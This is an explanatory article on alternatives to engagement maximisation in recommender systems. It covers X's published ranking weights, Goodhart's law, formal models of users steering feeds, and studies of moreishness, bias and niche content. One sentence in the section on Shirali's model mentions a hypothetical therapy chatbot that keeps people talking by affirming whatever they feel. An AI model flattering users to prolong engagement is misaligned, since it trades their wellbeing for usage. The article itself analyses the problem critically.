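# Alternatives to engagement maximisation in recommender systems: long-term returns, user enrichment and societal objectives

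## What a recommender optimises and what counts as engagement

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as videos, posts or products, for each user. Social media feeds, streaming services, news apps and online shops depend on them. Early recommenders filtered items to reduce information overload. Jannach (2022), in *Multi-Objective Recommender Systems*, finds that most research still treats recommendation as predicting which items are relevant to a person and putting those first.

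*A Survey of Real-World Recommender Systems* (Zou and Sun, 2025) reviewed 228 industrial papers whose methods had been tested live on real users. It found that shops and booking sites mainly want purchases, while news, music and video services want people to keep consuming, because time on the platform brings in advertising and subscriptions. Services that want people to keep consuming usually rank items by engagement, meaning recorded reactions such as clicks, likes, replies and viewing time. Critics object that people react to many things they would rather not have seen. One remedy is to change the system's objective, the quantity its engineers design the ranking to maximise.

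### From candidates to a ranked feed

A large platform holds too many items to run its best model on all of them each time someone opens the app. Zou and Sun describe the usual solution, which works in stages. A fast "recall" stage gathers candidates, a coarse ranking reduces their number, a slower and more accurate model does the fine ranking, and a re-ranking step adjusts the final list. The social network X, formerly Twitter, uses a similar process. In the notes to its published code, X (2026) says that candidates for the "For You" feed include posts from accounts the user follows and posts from elsewhere found by a machine-learning search. A neural network adapted from the language model Grok then ranks both together.

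What the ranking model produces is a set of probabilities. For each candidate post it estimates, from past behaviour, how likely this user is to like it, reply to it, share it and so on. The system then combines the estimates into one number and sorts by it:

score = sum of (weight × predicted probability of each reaction)

Suppose a like has weight 1 and a reply has weight 10. Post A has a 0.10 chance of a like and a 0.05 chance of a reply, so its score is 0.10 + 0.50 = 0.60. Post B has a 0.12 chance of a like but only a 0.01 chance of a reply, so its score is 0.12 + 0.10 = 0.22. Post A ranks higher because it is more likely to get a reply.

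Now the engineers add a third prediction: would this user, if asked, call the post "worth my time"? They give it weight 5.

| | Like (weight 1) | Reply (weight 10) | Score before | "Worth my time" (weight 5) | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.10 |
| Post B | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 1.72 |

Post B now ranks above post A. The result depends on the weight as much as on the prediction, since post A would have stayed ahead at any weight below 1.9. The company can estimate from data how likely a reply is, but someone there has to choose how much a reply should count relative to a favourable judgement.

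The new term also differs in kind from the other two because it concerns a person's judgement, not an action the platform can log, such as a like. The 0.30 is an estimate of how the person would answer if asked whether the post was worth their time, and a model would have to learn to make that estimate from the few users who do answer such questions. The estimate can differ from the person's answer, which can in turn differ from what they really think.

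### What X counts

X is unusual in having published much of its recommender system. Musk presented the January 2026 code release as a victory for transparency, but Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) reported that outside researchers thought it offered little help to anyone trying to understand the feed. X added the working values of the weights on 13 August 2026, according to Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026).

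The figures below come from *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, by an X user, Mick, who reviews each release of the code with the help of the AI model Claude. They are one person's reading of the early December 2026 release and cover only some of the 31 scores Mick counts.

| Predicted reaction | Weight |
|---|---|
| Reply, where the two accounts follow each other | 20 |
| Copying the link | 20 |
| Sending the post by direct message | 5 |
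| Following the author | 4 |
| Like | 0.708 |
| Click | 0.274 |
| Bookmark | 0 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| "Not interested" | −55.72 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

On these numbers, a 1 per cent chance that the user will tap "not interested" cancels a 79 per cent chance of a like. But the weights multiply probabilities, so a big weight may mean only that the reaction is rare. People report posts very rarely, for example. If the chance of a report is one in ten thousand, the penalty is 0.023, which is less than a 5 per cent chance of a like adds.

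The table also shows how much the definition of "engagement" depends on the platform's choices. A bookmark surely signals interest, but it adds nothing to the score here. A copied link counts about 28 times as much as a like, and in August the ratio was 40, according to Antipov's headline. The penalty for "not interested" has grown from 43.2 to 55.72 over the same months. Platforms often adjust such weights, as the Knight First Amendment Institute noted in its analysis of the formula Twitter published in 2023, so any list of them soon goes out of date.

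Mick also describes rules outside the sum that help determine the feed. For instance, a new post from an account with fewer than 50,000 followers can be shown to strangers at around the sixteenth position as a trial, and posts older than 48 hours drop out of "For You".

### Three things people call the objective

Arguments about what a platform "optimises for" often go wrong because the phrase can mean the ranking objective, the metric product teams use to judge changes, or the company's publicly stated goal.

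The ranking objective is the score. A team uses the metric to evaluate changes to the system. It runs an A/B test, giving the new version to one random group of users and the old version to another, and compares the groups on whatever the company cares about, which need not appear in the score. Zou and Sun note that at industrial scale even a 1 per cent improvement can be worth a lot of money. According to Jannach, Netflix treats customer retention as a main measure of success but has trouble tracing changes in retention to changes in its recommender, partly because retention is already high and the tests need very large samples.

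A company can shift its feed without rewriting the ranking formula. In *What are you optimizing for?*, Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021) studied how large platforms had modified their recommenders to serve values such as well-being and diversity, and found three points where engineers intervene. Engineers can add a goal to the model's training, track that goal at launch and favour changes that improve it, or remove and re-rank items at serving time. The launch decision is the least visible to outsiders, because published code doesn't record which versions a company tested and rejected, or why.

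The stated goal is the loosest of the three, as X shows. Musk said early on that Twitter should optimise "unregretted true human user minutes", a phrase Gizmodo quoted. By January 2025, in posts that Social Media Today reproduced, he gave the goal as maximising "unregretted user-seconds" and complained of negativity that "technically grows user time, but not unregretted user time". A year later he repeated the aim while promising to open the code, as Free Press Journal's *Tesla & SpaceX CEO Elon Musk To Open X Algorithm To Public* (2026) reported.

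This goal is quite demanding because it counts time on the site as good only if the user doesn't regret it later. But none of the weights that Mick lists applies to a prediction of regret. The closest are the penalties for "not interested", mutes, blocks and reports, which reflect objections to a particular post or author at the moment of seeing it. These penalties don't capture the regret of someone who scrolls for an hour, objects to nothing and later wishes they had gone to bed. X could still measure regret internally and use it to decide which changes to launch, so the weights don't prove that the stated goal is empty, but they do show that it differs from the ranking objective.

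Most of the figures made public measure only time spent. *Elon Musk’s new ‘user seconds’ metric is another curious chapter* (Robison, 2024) reported that in January 2024 Musk posted a graph of total user-seconds with a seven-day average of 360.7 billion. That count was not labelled "unregretted". In October 2026 Musk described new models that would better predict how long people view a post and whether they read it to the end, but X had not explained how much weight these predictions would have relative to the existing ones, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026).

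Users were spending nearly 40 per cent more time on X by late November 2026 than at the start of the year, according to an analysis by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, summarised in EconoTimes' *X user time rises nearly 40% since January, newsletter finds* (2026). Spider's Web's *Użytkownicy X angażują się coraz mocniej* (2026) pointed out that the analyst could not fully explain the rise and did not rule out a fault in the data. Even if the figure is right, it doesn't show whether X is meeting its goal, because on Musk's own account the total also rises with time that users regret. Musk once polled users on whether the feed was better than six months before, but the poll is weak evidence because the shares that Gizmodo reported add up to more than 100 per cent and the voters were whoever happened to see the post.

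### Proxies and Goodhart's law

X's problem with regret is a general one. A well-meaning designer would like to maximise utility, meaning how much an item or visit is worth to the user by the user's own considered judgement. Log files don't contain utility, so designers use a proxy, a measurable quantity that replaces one they cannot measure directly. Engagement is the most readily available proxy.

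Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. Clickbait is the standard example in recommender systems. Clicks are a reasonable sign of interest when headlines are honest, but early systems ranked items by expected clicks and so, Stray and colleagues write, rewarded attention-grabbing titles regardless of the quality of the content. Such ranking favours the items whose click rate most overstates their worth, and publishers, seeing what gets shown, write more of them. Jannach adds that readers who have been fooled by a headline may later stop trusting the recommendations.

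Engineers responded with better proxies. Yahoo and Facebook introduced "dwell time", how long a reader stays on a page before coming back, and Facebook also compared clicks with shares. These measures were harder to game but still crude. Stray and colleagues report that most large systems came to rely on classifiers, models that learn to recognise clickbait from examples labelled by people. Fixing one problem can create another, and they warn that moving from clicks to time in the app may reduce clickbait but increase addiction. Facebook later adopted "meaningful social interactions" as a proxy for well-being.

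People on X also have an incentive to write posts that solicit replies, because the ranking system gives some replies a weight of 20. According to Mick, X introduced labels in November 2026 for posts that push people to reply, share or click. X describes the reply label as meaning that "predicted replies are not counted" when the system ranks such a post. The public code omits one switch, so Mick could not confirm that the rule is in force.

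### Reading preferences from behaviour

The use of engagement rests on an idea from economics called revealed preference, which holds that people's choices are the best evidence of what they want, better than what they say. People can say they want something without acting on it, and surveys are slow and easy to answer carelessly, while a platform records billions of choices for free. Relying on choices also spares the company from deciding what is good for people. But the inference is sound only if a person's choices express a reasonably stable preference, and there is evidence that on feeds they often don't. Stray and colleagues cite research in which many people said they watched more television than they endorsed in retrospect.

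Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. They surveyed 715 American X users on 19 basic values, from humility to hedonism, and scored the posts in each user's feeds against the answers. The accounts people chose to follow mostly matched their values, but the "For You" algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with them. Spider's Web reports that the posts participants replied to showed a similar mismatch. If so, the algorithm was following its data accurately when it gave people more of what they reacted to, including things they disliked. Michael Bernstein, one of the researchers, told Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) that people engage sometimes out of agreement and sometimes out of anger, and that platforms treat both as a desire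 for more.

The study is limited as evidence about utility. Its data are from September and October 2024, well before the current weights. A post can also be worth reading even if it conflicts with the reader's values. Someone who values tolerance, for example, may have good reasons to read an intolerant post and reply to it.

Psychologists often describe this kind of conflict as one between system 1, which is fast, automatic and impulsive, and system 2, which is slower and more reflective. The angry reply comes from system 1, and the judgement an hour later that the quarrel wasted an evening comes from system 2. A user has inconsistent preferences when their choices in the moment differ from what they want on reflection. The two systems are a simplification, since most decisions mix habit with thought. The reflective answer also isn't always more accurate, because people can convince themselves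 that they like documentaries they don't enjoy. The distinction is still useful because it gives formal models a simple way to represent a user who clicks on one thing and wants another.

Three alternative objectives are meant to reflect more closely what users, or their societies, have reason to want. Ranking for long-term returns treats a user's continued visits over weeks or months as evidence of utility. Ranking for enrichment scores items by the value a user gets from consuming them, as distinct from their immediate appeal. Ranking for a societal objective scores items by their effects on a community or on public life, such as hostility between political parties, as well as on the user.

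## What users must do when the objective stays fixed

A platform that ranks by engagement still learns from what its users do, so people who dislike their feed can try to change it by reacting differently. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, uses a mathematical model to work out when this is worth the effort. The paper defines the burden of alignment as the shortest planning horizon a user needs for steering the algorithm to be worthwhile, so when the burden is high, only patient people will try.

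### Who decides what

In the model, system 2 decides whether to engage with a recommended item, and system 1 then decides how long the engagement lasts. For example, someone may reasonably open a video app for one clip and still be watching forty minutes later. The user gets some utility from each engagement, which Shirali calls the reward, while the algorithm's gain is the time the user spends.

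The interaction runs as follows:

1. Users commit to a strategy, meaning how likely they are to engage with each kind of item.
2. The algorithm, which knows these strategies and how common each type of user is, recommends whatever will bring the most engagement over time.
3. The user engages or refuses. The algorithm revises its estimate of the user's type and recommends again.

Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower makes the best response to it. The platform leads in most earlier models of recommenders, but Shirali makes users the leader, on the grounds that platforms have enough data to work out how people behave and adapt to it. Committing first is usually an advantage, so the setup is fairly favourable to users.

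There are two items. Item a is more tempting, meaning it holds everyone's attention for longer, but item b is more rewarding for some users. In one of Shirali's examples, a listener wants calm music (item b) while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting (item a). A "type" is what a person wants in a given session, so the same listener may be a different type in the evening, when they want the singer and their interests match the algorithm's objective.

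If the working listener accepts everything, the algorithm has no reason to play calm music, because the singer brings more listening time. Refusing the singer signals the listener's type, since people who prefer the singer wouldn't refuse. It also reduces the listening time gained by recommending the singer. If the singer holds attention twice as long, calm music brings in more listening time only when the listener accepts the singer's songs less than half the time. But this listener still gets some value from those songs, and loses it with each refusal.

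### The critical horizon

Suppose calm music is worth 10 to the listener and the singer is worth 8. The listener discounts the future by a factor γ per recommendation, so that with γ = 0.8 a reward one step away counts for 80 per cent of its value. The algorithm begins by recommending the singer. If the listener always accepts, the total value is

8 + 8γ + 8γ² + … = 8 / (1 − γ)

If the listener refuses, they get nothing at the first step and calm music from then on:

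0 + 10γ + 10γ² + … = 10γ / (1 − γ)

Refusing is better when 10γ is greater than 8, so γ must be above 0.8. Shirali converts the discount factor into an "effective horizon", 1 / (1 − γ), which is roughly how many recommendations ahead the user takes into account. At γ = 0.8 the horizon is 5 steps. For any two rewards, the user refuses only if

horizon > r(b) / (r(b) − r(a))

where r(a) and r(b) are the rewards from the two items. A listener with a shorter horizon accepts the singer every time, and over 100 recommendations gets 800 units of reward. One who refused at the start would get 990.

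The threshold is very sensitive to the gap between the rewards. With rewards of 10 and 9.5 it is 20 steps, while with 10 and 2 it is only 1.25. So the burden on users is heaviest where each poor recommendation does the least harm. If the tempting item is worth nothing to the user, they lose nothing by refusing it, and anyone who looks ahead at all will refuse. The model therefore applies mainly to content that people half want, and less to content they can't stand.

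This threshold applies only when the user's type is too rare to steer the algorithm easily. The algorithm compares the extra time everyone else would spend if shown the tempting item with the time it would lose to refusals. If enough users are committed to refusing, it recommends item b first, and those users never have to give anything up.

Users who refuse a recommendation can be "too rare" even when they are a large majority. Suppose the singer would hold any user for 20 minutes and calm music for 10, but some users refuse the singer while the rest accept whatever they get. An algorithm that considers only the next recommendation will open with calm music once more than half of users would refuse the singer. For an algorithm with a discount factor of 0.9, Shirali's formula implies that the refusers must outnumber the others by more than ten to one. The algorithm wastes only one recommendation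 on each refuser before switching to calm music, whereas playing calm music to the other users would lose ten minutes per user at every step.

### An extra click

A user can communicate with the algorithm by refusing an item, but then has to give up that item. Shirali therefore adds another signal, such as a small button that the user can click to show disinterest. The click takes some effort and brings no direct benefit, but the algorithm can detect it.

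Let the click cost 1, and let the singer again hold attention twice as long as calm music. A patient listener's best strategy is now to click and to accept the singer just under half the time. The first step is worth about ½ × 8 − 1 = 3, and calm music follows. This beats accepting the singer every time if

3 + 10γ / (1 − γ) > 8 / (1 − γ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ gives 3 + 7γ > 8, so γ must be above 5/7 and the horizon above 3.5 steps. The table compares the total value of the three strategies for listeners with different amounts of patience.

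| Strategy | First step | Each later step | γ = 0.7 (horizon 3.3) | γ = 0.8 (horizon 5) | γ = 0.9 (horizon 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always accept the singer | 8 | 8 | 26.7 | 40 | 80 |
| Refuse the singer | 0 | 10 | 23.3 | 40 | 90 |
| Click, and accept the singer about half the time | 3 | 10 | 26.3 | 43 | 93 |

Clicking the button isn't enough if the listener goes on accepting the singer, because the algorithm maximises engagement. Even with proof that this listener preferred calm music, it would keep playing the singer as long as the singer kept them listening for longer. The click shows what the listener prefers, but only refusals make the singer worse for engagement than calm music. For the same reason, even a button that took no effort to click would lower the threshold only to 3.

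Two conditions apply. The user's type must again be too rare to steer the algorithm easily, and the effort of clicking must be less than the enjoyment it saves, which here is half of 8, or 4. If the effort is greater than that, the listener does better to refuse outright, and the threshold goes back to 5. The second condition matters most for very absorbing content. If the singer held attention ten times as long as calm music, the listener could accept only a tenth of the singer's songs, worth 0.8, and a click that took an effort of 1 would no longer be worthwhile.

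### What the model assumes

Shirali's results are proofs about an idealised setting, with no experiments. They assume the algorithm knows users' strategies, which is why a single refusal is enough to change the recommendations in the example. A real system has to learn from noisy behaviour. If the listener had to refuse ten times before the calm music started, the threshold would be about 45 steps by the same arithmetic.

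Some evidence suggests that one refusal is far from enough. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran automated TikTok accounts with an established history of watching cooking videos. Over the next 200 videos, cooking made up 30.5 per cent of the feed for accounts that kept watching it, 16 per cent for accounts that skipped everything and 4.75 per cent for accounts that marked cooking videos "Not Interested". In a longer test, accounts that skipped 200 videos and then went back to watching their old topic received significantly more of it than accounts that kept skipping. This happened in all five runs on cooking, four of five on fitness and two of five on sports betting. Shirali's users commit to one strategy, but a real person who goes back to watching may have to start again. However, the accounts were automated and each followed a single topic, and Kaplan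 and colleagues don't claim that people would see the same effects.

The burden of 5 or 45 steps depends on what counts as a step. For short videos, 45 steps might take a quarter of an hour. In Shirali's example of a therapy chatbot that keeps people talking by affirming whatever they feel, a step could be a whole conversation.

The model also assumes that users know their own rewards. Someone who isn't sure whether calm music would help them work can't calculate whether it is worth holding out for. The model leaves out content creators, who in practice adjust their work to what the algorithm promotes.

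### Evidence that people steer their feeds

The model matters little in practice unless people try to influence their recommendations. *Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) found in a large online survey that people choose content partly to shape what they will see later. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) then tested this by observing how people used a custom-built music player. The study recruited 750 participants and analysed the results for 657.

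Each participant had two five-minute listening sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart songs. The music player chose songs at random, whatever the participant did, so only the instructions differed between groups. Half the participants expected personalised recommendations at the end, while the researchers told the other half that the study was about the general population's tastes. Before the second session, a third of participants read that the algorithm would pay more attention to likes and dislikes, a third that it would pay more attention to listening time, and a third got no such information.

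People who thought likes and dislikes mattered most used them 11.7 times on average, compared with 6.4 times for those who thought listening time mattered most. Expecting personal recommendations raised the number of likes and dislikes by 3.6. It also led people to skip more songs within the first five seconds and spend less time on each song, as if they were getting through more music to give more feedback.

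Participants may just have been doing what they thought the researchers wanted. Cen and colleagues reply that behaviour the instructions never mentioned also changed, such as clicks on the player's other controls. But the information about the algorithm had no clearly greater effect on people who expected recommendations, although they had more reason to use it, which fits the paper's interpretation less well. Some of the effect may be habit carried over from services like Spotify.

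The prospect of recommendations added 4.7 likes and dislikes among people who used music recommenders more than once a week, but only 1.5 among less frequent users. This fits Shirali's idea of a horizon, since people with more future listening at stake seem to put in more effort, although the estimates are imprecise.

When asked about their own accounts, about 47 per cent of participants described steering their recommendations, 28 per cent did not, and the rest gave unclear answers. The 47 per cent is a rough figure because ChatGPT sorted the answers in ten separate sessions and the results varied widely. One person wanted more punk, so they gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated. Others browsed in private mode, kept several accounts, or avoided getting too many similar songs by ignoring ones they liked. Separate accounts are a sensible response to the problem of types, because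 the algorithm does not have to infer which of a person's interests is active.

The experiment shows that people adapt their behaviour to what they believe about an algorithm. Shirali's users must do something harder, resisting a tempting item for the sake of a better feed, and the experiment doesn't show that people can do this. Cen and colleagues also leave open whether steering makes people better off.

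Some people also try to change what others see. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2025) reports a survey of 100 users, 32 of whom had reacted to content, or avoided reacting, for that reason. In Shirali's model too, how easily one type can steer depends on what the other types do. Fedorova and colleagues simulated a campaign on data from the book site Goodreads, in which 80 per cent of the readers who mainly liked popular books also added niche titles to their shelves. Recommendations for readers with niche tastes improved a great deal, and overall accuracy hardly changed. So other people can take on some of the burden, but many of them have to act together for somebody else's benefit.

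### What a different objective would change

Shirali suggests that reconsidering the platform's objective, "if modifiable", would reduce the burden on users, and names long-term returns, user enrichment and societal objectives as alternatives. Shirali makes this suggestion in the paper's discussion, without analysing any of the alternatives, and adds that they often depend on mental states that the platform would have to infer from behaviour.

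The model lets us infer how much a better objective could achieve. If the algorithm maximised users' rewards instead of their listening time, the conflict of interest would disappear, and the algorithm would play calm music once it recognised the working listener. But if most people prefer the singer, it would still open with the singer, and if it learned only from refusals, the listener would still have to give up 8 now to get 10 later. The calculation is unchanged, so the threshold is still 5 steps.

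However, the button becomes much more useful because the listener no longer has to make the singer unprofitable and can click and enjoy the song anyway. The first step is worth 8 − 1 = 7, and the threshold falls to 1.5 steps, from 3.5 under the engagement objective. Users with common tastes would gain even without a button. If the other users' preferences were the mirror image of the listener's, a simple majority would be enough for the algorithm to open with calm music, without anyone refusing anything.

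This is the best case because it assumes that the new objective matches what users value. A feed ranked for a societal objective could still show individual users many items they want to avoid.

A platform that changes its objective also inherits data from people who were steering the old system. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023) model this problem in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, with the platform moving first and users adapting to it. They find that steering can help a platform in the short term, because users supply cues it would otherwise miss. But data collected under one algorithm then poorly predict how people would behave under another. For example, a new system trained on the log would count the thumbs-up for the Blink-182 song as enjoyment, when the user gave it to request more punk.

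## Why behaviour does not reveal what users value

A company that wants to rank by utility has to find out what its users value, but it has data only on what they did. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2023) use the title term for the task of working back from observed behaviour to the mental state that produced it.

Their example is an imaginary "smart pantry" that tracks what its owner eats and restocks itself to match. It never runs out of milk, and it sometimes orders a new food that the owner likes. But the owner can't resist Doritos, and has coped so far by keeping only a few small bags in the house. The pantry's records show that Doritos never last long, so it orders more and more large bags. The manufacturer gains nothing from this, since it only wants a satisfied customer who will recommend the pantry to friends. The pantry correctly predicts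 what the owner will eat, but the owner ends up eating far more Doritos than they want to.

Sonar poses the same kind of problem. A submarine's instruments record how long a pulse of sound takes to return. A two-second echo means the object is 1,500 metres away if sound travels at 1,500 metres per second, but 1,450 metres away if it travels at 1,450. The crew need physics to work out the speed, which depends on the water's temperature, pressure and salinity. Inferring what users value from their clicks also requires a theory, but this is easier to miss because people think they already know what a click means.

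More behavioural data doesn't supply a theory of how behaviour relates to what users value. Ten years of records from a pantry might be enough to predict to the day when a bag of food will be empty, but they wouldn't show whether the owner was glad to have eaten it. Lerman (2026) argues in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* that more data may even make matters worse. Quick emotional reactions are more frequent than considered ones and more alike from person to person, so a system that aims for accurate predictions will learn them best. Lerman bases this argument on earlier research and doesn't measure the effect.

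A psychological model must also describe quantitatively how mental states lead to behaviour. Psychologists often establish only the direction of an effect, for instance that people rely more on stereotypes when they act without thinking, but an engineer who wants to correct a ranking needs to know how much more. This approach has had modest success in search engines. People tend to click on the top results even when better ones appear lower down, and once eye-tracking studies had measured this "position bias", engineers could allow for it when they used clicks to improve the ranking.

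Kleinberg and Mullainathan suggest comparing behaviours that differ in how automatic they are, much as Facebook compared clicks with shares to catch clickbait. But even the more deliberate behaviour, such as reading an article to the end, may be partly automatic. To estimate what a fully deliberate person would choose, the engineer must therefore assume how the bias from automatic behaviour shrinks as people think harder than they did in the data.

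### Value, span and moreishness

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, built a simple model of this kind for a feed that shows one item after another. Three numbers describe the content:

- Value (v) is what an average item is worth to system 2 while the user still wants to be there.
- Span (q) is the probability, after each item, that system 2 wants another.
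- Moreishness (p) is the probability that an item appeals to system 1, in which case the user goes straight on to the next one, whatever system 2 wants.

A fourth number, W, is the value of the outside option, which is whatever the user would otherwise do with the time. An item that has value to system 2 therefore brings a net gain of v − W, and an item that has none brings a net loss of W.

On average, system 2 wants 1/(1 − q) items. The user may not leave at that point, because system 1 carries on for another p/(1 − p) items on average. This gives

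session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The platform can observe session length, which is the model's measure of engagement, but not the user's utility. Users who expect negative utility from a visit stay away, in which case session length and utility are both zero.

Suppose an average item is worth 2 and the outside option is worth 1. The table compares two kinds of content, with invented numbers.

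| | Span | Moreishness | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science videos | 0.8 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 5 − 1 = 4 |
| Gossip videos | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 2 − 4 = −2 |

Science videos and gossip videos both keep the user watching for six items, but the user ends up better off after the science videos and worse off after the gossip. Someone who foresaw this loss wouldn't open the app for gossip, so it falls on people who didn't plan the visit, such as those who came across a clip that a friend had shared on another site.

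A larger sample would not help the platform tell these two cases apart. Span and moreishness affect session length in the same way, so swapping their values leaves the whole distribution of session lengths unchanged, including the average.

A change to the app's design could reveal a difference between gossip viewers and science viewers. If the app paused before a randomly chosen item, gossip viewers would already have had enough in four cases out of six, and science viewers in one out of six. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that if many users leave straight after a suggested break, the content is probably very moreish. Unlike a break, autoplay gives system 2 fewer chances to take over.

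### How rising engagement can end in quitting

Now suppose the platform makes the science videos steadily harder to stop watching, without changing their value or span.

| Moreishness | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.833 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

Each extra item viewed lowers the user's utility by one unit. A team running A/B tests would see each change succeed until sessions reached ten items, and the next such change would make the user quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when content varies only in moreishness, the content that maximises engagement always leaves the user with zero utility, on the point of quitting. This may be why people who delete their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

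The drop is sudden because the model follows a single user who correctly predicts how visits will turn out. Real users have different outside options and would leave a few at a time. A platform that tracked how many people came, as well as how long they stayed, could notice the problem early. Ranking for long-term returns relies on a similar idea. The model also leaves out habit, which may keep people coming back even when visits leave them worse off. In that case, the number of visitors would be misleading too.

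Moreishness isn't always bad for the user, since gripping videos are often more enjoyable. If the value of the science videos rose in step with their moreishness, from 2 towards 3, utility would be highest at a moreishness of about 0.55, where it would be 6.5 instead of 5. But engagement would keep rising until moreishness reached about 0.9, where the user's gain would again be zero.

Engagement can also mislead for reasons other than poor self-control. The paper proves that if the most engaging content isn't the best for the user, it is either more moreish than the best content or has a longer span and a lower value. For example, a long series of instructional videos has a longer span and a lower value than one short video that would have been enough. Engagement is a good guide when nothing on the platform is very moreish and all items have about the same value.

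### Facebook's feed and friend suggestions

Algorithms that learn from behaviour should pick up more unwanted bias where people act more automatically. *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) tested this on Facebook's News Feed algorithm, which ranks posts from a user's friends, and its People You May Know algorithm, which suggests new friends. In a survey of 300 people, respondents reported deliberating more over adding a friend than over reacting to a post.

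In the main study, 662 American users shared their screens in video interviews. Interviewers noted the apparent race of whoever wrote each of the first 60 posts, and participants rated how much they wanted to see each person's post, from 1 ("can skip") to 7. Among posts that users wanted equally, those by friends of the user's own race appeared 1.19 places higher than those by other friends. The researchers found no detectable gap in friend suggestions, which 436 of the participants went through, and could rule out one larger than about 0.19 places.

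A second study with 200 people in India compared Hindus and Muslims. Posts from the user's own religious group appeared 1.11 places higher in the feed. The gap in friend suggestions was about 0.2 places, though the sample was too small to rule out a gap of up to about 0.8.

The American participants rated posts from their own group and from other groups about equally. Their own group accounted for 44.7 per cent of the posts they most wanted to see and 50.5 per cent of the first ten posts in their feeds. It accounted for 59.9 per cent of the last ten posts they had reacted to or commented on, though this figure comes from only 102 people. The share in their feeds was therefore between the share they said they wanted and the share they engaged with.

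The two algorithms differ in many ways besides how much thought people give to their choices, as Agan and colleagues acknowledge. The ratings also measured different things, since participants said how much they wanted to see a post but only how familiar a suggested friend was.

In a laboratory experiment designed to isolate the effect of haste, 981 people chose four films from a list of recommendations. The recommendations carried randomly assigned strangers' names, which suggested the race and gender of the recommender. Some participants had five minutes and a clock that counted down in milliseconds, while others had fifteen minutes and were told that this was plenty. The 753 participants in a second version were all white men.

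| | Own-group advantage in choices, unhurried | Hurried | Own-group advantage in the trained ranking, unhurried | Hurried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 1.4 points | 3.1 points | about 1 place | 2.7 places |
| Second experiment | 0.8 points | 0.5 points | 1.9 places | 3.3 places |

The right-hand columns show the results of training a small recommender on each set of choices. In the first experiment, hurried people favoured their own group more, and so did the recommender trained on their choices. In the second, neither gap in people's choices was statistically significant, although the recommenders' rankings differed as predicted. Agan and colleagues explain that a trained model averages out much of the noise in individual choices, so it can expose a bias too small to detect in the choices themselves. But the second experiment gives no sign that hurry made the men's choices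 more biased, so only the first provides evidence of that effect.

### Losing utility when users choose well

Engagement can mislead even if users have perfect self-control. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models users who always pick the option they value most. On each visit the platform offers two items, and the user takes one or neither. Popular items are worth 1 to everyone, with some random variation. Niche items are worth −1 to most people but a great deal to a small minority. If the minority is 1 per cent of users, each niche item is worth 99 to them, so its average value across all users is zero.

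The platform counts only whether the user takes something. Users offered two popular items take one about 84 per cent of the time. If a niche item replaces one of them, the figure falls to 76 per cent for most users and rises to nearly 100 per cent for the minority who love the niche item. A gain of 16 percentage points for one user in a hundred can't make up for a loss of 8 or 9 points for the rest, however much that one user loves the item. When the minority is small enough, a platform that maximises engagement never shows niche items, so it never collects the data it would need to find out who wants them.

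The paper's alternative is to offer one item of each kind until a user's choices suggest that they aren't in the minority, and then only popular items. For a platform with a discount factor of 0.99 per visit, this lowers engagement by 0.12 per cent and raises utility by 53.4 per cent. For a platform that optimises only for the current visit, it would lower engagement by 10.6 per cent and raise utility by 29.3 per cent.

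The size of the gain depends heavily on the assumption that rarer tastes are proportionately more intense. As the minority shrinks, its total gain stays about the same, so a handful of people receive nearly all of the gain. The small loss of engagement is more plausible, because users who dislike the niche item can usually take the popular one next to it, and a patient platform needs only a few visits to identify them. Besbes and colleagues also ran simulations in which the platform didn't know the distribution of tastes, and found large gains in utility with little lost engagement in some cases but not all.

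### Telling goals from mistakes

Each of these models rests on an assumption about how people choose. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that some such assumption is unavoidable. It treats behaviour as the result of a person's goals and a "planner", which is the person's way of turning goals into actions, including any biases and mistakes. Even if an observer knew exactly what the person would do in every possible situation, any set of goals could be paired with a planner that produces exactly that behaviour. The proof takes one line, because a planner can produce the behaviour regardless of the goals.

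Take someone who watches videos until two in the morning. All of these explanations fit:

- They want to watch until two, and they choose perfectly.
- They want the exact opposite of everything they do, and they fail every time.
- They have no goals and act mechanically.
- They want to watch for twenty minutes but find it hard to stop.

Most people would find the last explanation the most plausible. Armstrong and Mindermann show that Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest of the theories that fit equally well, doesn't help here. The first three explanations are among the shortest possible, because each consists of the behaviour plus one simple rule. The last also has to specify how hard the person finds it to stop, at what times and with which videos. The claim that realistic explanations are longer rests on informal argument, not proof, and a description's length depends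 partly on the language used to write it.

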